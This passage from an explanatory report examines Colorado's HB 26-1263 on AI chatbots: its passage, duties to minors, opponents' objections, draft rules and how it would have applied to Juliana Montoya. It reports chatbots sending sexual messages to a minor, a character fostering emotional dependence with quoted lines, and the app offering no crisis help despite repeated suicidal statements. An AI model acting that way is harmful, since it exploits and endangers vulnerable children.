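The ban is also only company policy. A new owner could reverse it, and it does not apply to other companies' chatbots. Denver7's *Colorado parents and advocates say the AI chatbot bill doesn't do enough* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots, and about three in ten used them daily.

### Colorado's House Bill 26-1263

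Democratic representatives Sean Camacho and Javier Mabrey introduced the bill on 19 February 2026. Iman Jodeh, a Democrat, and John Carson, a Republican, sponsored it in the Senate. The House passed it 40–24 in April, and the Senate passed an amended version 24–11 on 11 May. The House accepted the Senate's changes the next day, and Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 29 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026).

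The law covers AI services that are open to the public and mainly simulate human conversation. Its exemptions include some business tools and video game characters that talk only about the game. Companies must estimate their users' ages. When they know that a user is under 18, they must make clear that the chatbot is not human, avoid using rewards to keep the child engaged, and take steps to prevent sexual content and emotional dependence. They must also offer privacy and account controls to the child or a parent.

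Some duties also protect adults. Companies must tell all users that they are talking to AI, have a protocol for responding to suicidal statements, and not present a chatbot's output as equivalent to the services of a licensed professional. From July 2027 they must also report each year to the state's Department of Law, which will publish the information on its website, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026).

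The attorney general enforces the law, but accounts of the penalty differ. The bill originally set a fine of $1,000 per violation, and the April version, in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), raised it to $5,000. After the final vote, Healthier Colorado, which had campaigned for the bill, still gave the figure as $1,000 in *Colorado General Assembly Sends Conversational AI Safety Bill to Governor’s Desk* (2026). Two weeks later, the group's *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026) put it at $20,000, citing the state's general consumer protection law. The $20,000 figure is probably right, because the legislature's summary of the final act mentions no special penalty, which suggests that the Senate removed the bill's own fine and left the general one to apply.

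The law's effect also depends heavily on how the attorney general, Phil Weiser, interprets it. The act did not require him to write rules for chatbots, but his office decided that companies needed clearer instructions. It filed a draft in August 2026 and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), is the best guide so far to what the law's vaguer phrases might mean, though the final rules may differ.

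### Why Montoya opposed the bill

Montoya testified against the bill before committees in both chambers. "No bill is better than this bill," she told the House committee in March. She said it would give parents false assurance that their children were safe, which she called "quite simply dangerous", according to Colorado Newsline. Her concern was plausible, because parents who believe the state has made chatbots safe may check their children's phones less often.

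Montoya objected most to the bill's wording. As introduced, it required companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent sexual content and emotional dependence. Antonia Merzon, of the Colorado nonprofit Blue Rising, said this let companies decide what was reasonable and would "codify the status quo". In April, Camacho moved the Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment*, which changed the standard for sexual content to "technically feasible" measures. Montoya thought this also gave companies too much power, because they could argue that a protection wasn't feasible. She said that if they could not stop their products from exploiting children, they should "keep them off the shelves", according to the Miami Herald's *Colorado Senate approves bill regulating AI chatbots* (2026).

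Montoya's account of Juliana's last months helps explain why the sexual content provision mattered so much to her. Based on her reading of the chat logs, she told lawmakers that chatbots had groomed her daughter, and that Juliana then expressed shame to a new chatbot and told it more than 50 times that she wanted to take her life. Montoya also said that the chatbot never offered help, although Hero did advise Juliana to go to therapy.

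Other opponents objected to a House committee amendment that replaced "minor users" with "minor account holders", which they said would leave out children who used an adult's account or lied about their age. The final law covers both groups. The opponents also complained that the committee had added an overly narrow technical definition concerning algorithms that recognise emotion.

Dawn Reinfeld, also of Blue Rising, accused lawmakers of ignoring bereaved parents while letting big technology companies help write their own regulations. Montoya said the companies had "undoubtedly" been involved behind the scenes, but this was only a suspicion. Healthier Colorado said the industry had not written the bill. The opponents at the Senate hearing also included Mothers Against Media Addiction, the National Parents Union and Laura Marquez-Garrett of the Social Media Victims Law Center, according to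 the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1263* (2026).

### The sponsors' case

Camacho argued that existing law did not require chatbot companies to consider their users' well-being, and that the state could not wait another year to act. He defended "reasonable measures" as a familiar legal standard, like a landlord's duty to keep a home habitable. Under such a standard, the company first chooses which measures to take. He was right that it does not have the final say, because the attorney general can challenge its choices, but a child may already have been harmed before anyone does.

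Jodeh said the sponsors left the wording flexible on purpose so that the law would keep up with technology that might change within months, according to CBS News' *Colorado AI chatbot bill signed into law restricting interactions with children*. A list of specific safeguards would be easier to enforce but could soon be out of date.

Healthier Colorado argued that "technically feasible" depends only on whether a system is capable of something, so a company cannot object that a safeguard costs too much. The draft rules partly support this reading. The attorney general's office would consider whether other companies already use a similar safeguard, and whether the company could have reduced the risk by "choosing not to deploy" the chatbot at all. The second factor is close to what Montoya wanted, but it is only one of several, and a company could still argue that no available filter catches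 everything.

The sponsors also had a political reason for accepting a weaker bill. Mabrey suggested that Polis, a wealthy technology investor who had often opposed new business regulation, might veto anything stronger. Polis could not run again in 2026, and Mabrey hoped the next governor would be less hesitant about regulation.

Both sides wanted stronger rules eventually but disagreed about whether this law would make them easier to get. The sponsors saw it as a first step they could build on the following year. Montoya thought it would take several years to close the loopholes the law had created. In May, she and several other parents wrote to Polis opposing the bill, and she asked him to veto it. After he signed it, she said she wanted to help shape new legislation in Colorado's next session. She was also meeting members of Congress about several federal bills.

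### Senator Mullica's amendment

The part of the law most clearly connected to Juliana is an amendment by Kyle Mullica, a Democratic senator from Thornton whose district includes Montoya's home. He cited Juliana's death when he proposed requiring chatbots to shut down any conversation that turned sexual. According to the Miami Herald, this would apply even if the chatbot produced the sexual content unprompted. The Senate adopted the amendment but rejected another, which Mullica also voted for, that would have addressed Montoya's concerns about the phrase "technically feasible".

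Mullica's amendment stayed in the bill because the House accepted the Senate's version, but what it covers is less clear. The Colorado General Assembly's summary describes a duty to stop engaging "in response to a user prompt" about sexual conduct with a minor, and does not mention conversations that the chatbot starts. This matters because Montoya says chatbots started all of Juliana's sexual conversations. The draft rules refer to two sexual-content provisions that were not in the House's April version, so one of them may cover chatbots that start such conversations. Montoya still opposed the bill after the amendment passed, calling its language "very loose".

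### What the law would have required in Juliana's case

If the law had been in force in autumn 2023, most of its protections for children would have depended on the company knowing that Juliana was a minor. Under the draft rules, a company could not rely only on the age a user types in and would also have to consider signs such as repeated talk about school. Juliana's early chats with Hero were about classes and friends, so if she had given a false age, the company should have had reason to question it. But the company would choose how to estimate ages, and if it had mistaken her for an adult, she would have had only the protections that apply to everyone.

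Once the company knew Juliana's age, it would have had to tell her that Hero was AI. The draft rules call for a notice that stays on the screen throughout the conversation, in type at least as large as any other text. The notice could help a child who thinks a person is typing, but it would do less for one who knows the character is artificial and has grown attached to it anyway.

The ban on rewards would probably have changed little for Juliana. It covers points and similar incentives that a company gives at unpredictable intervals to encourage more use, and the draft rules add examples such as badges and login streaks. In the published messages, Hero offered her affection and constant attention, which are not rewards of this kind.

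The provision on emotional dependence comes closer to what Hero wrote. Under the draft rules, the attorney general's office would ask whether a company had tested its safeguards against chatbots that present themselves as a child's preferred relationship, or as uniquely able to understand the child. "I'll never leave you out Kin!" and "We have to work through this together, you and I" come close to this, but a company could defend both as ordinary kindness. According to the legislature's summary, this provision also requires "technically feasible" measures, whereas the draft rules, citing the act's subsections, refer to "reasonable measures". Under either wording, a company must try to prevent such messages, but it has not necessarily broken the law if one gets through.

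The company would also have had to take technically feasible steps to prevent the sexual messages that other characters sent. Mullica's amendment might have required one chatbot to end the conversation when Juliana told it to "quit it", depending on how courts read the final wording.

The law would have made the clearest difference when Juliana told Hero that she was suicidal. The company would have needed a protocol that referred her to a crisis service, whatever age it thought she was, and that alone would have improved on what the app did in 2023. The protocol must also include a way to escalate "repeated or severe crisis indicators". Under the draft rules, these include suicidal statements that recur across a user's conversations, and Juliana made 55 such statements.

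But the company would largely have decided what escalation meant. The draft rules suggest that companies describe whether and when a human reviews a conversation, and when they contact emergency services, but do not require them to do either. The published summaries of the law do not mention any duty to tell a parent. Such a duty could do harm, because children who fear their parents might stop confiding in anyone if they expected the app to report them. Still, an alert to Juliana's mother could have mattered a great deal.

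Parental controls alone would not have filled that gap. Montoya could have used them only if she had known that her daughter had an account, and the law requires companies to offer the controls but not to find the parents.

The annual report could have exposed the missing safeguard, though it would not have identified Juliana either, because it cannot include personal information about users. The draft rules suggest that companies explain any circumstances in which they detect a risk of suicide but neither provide crisis resources nor involve a human. Companies would also be asked for the total number of conversations alongside the number of crisis referrals, so a service with millions of conversations and no referrals would have stood out.
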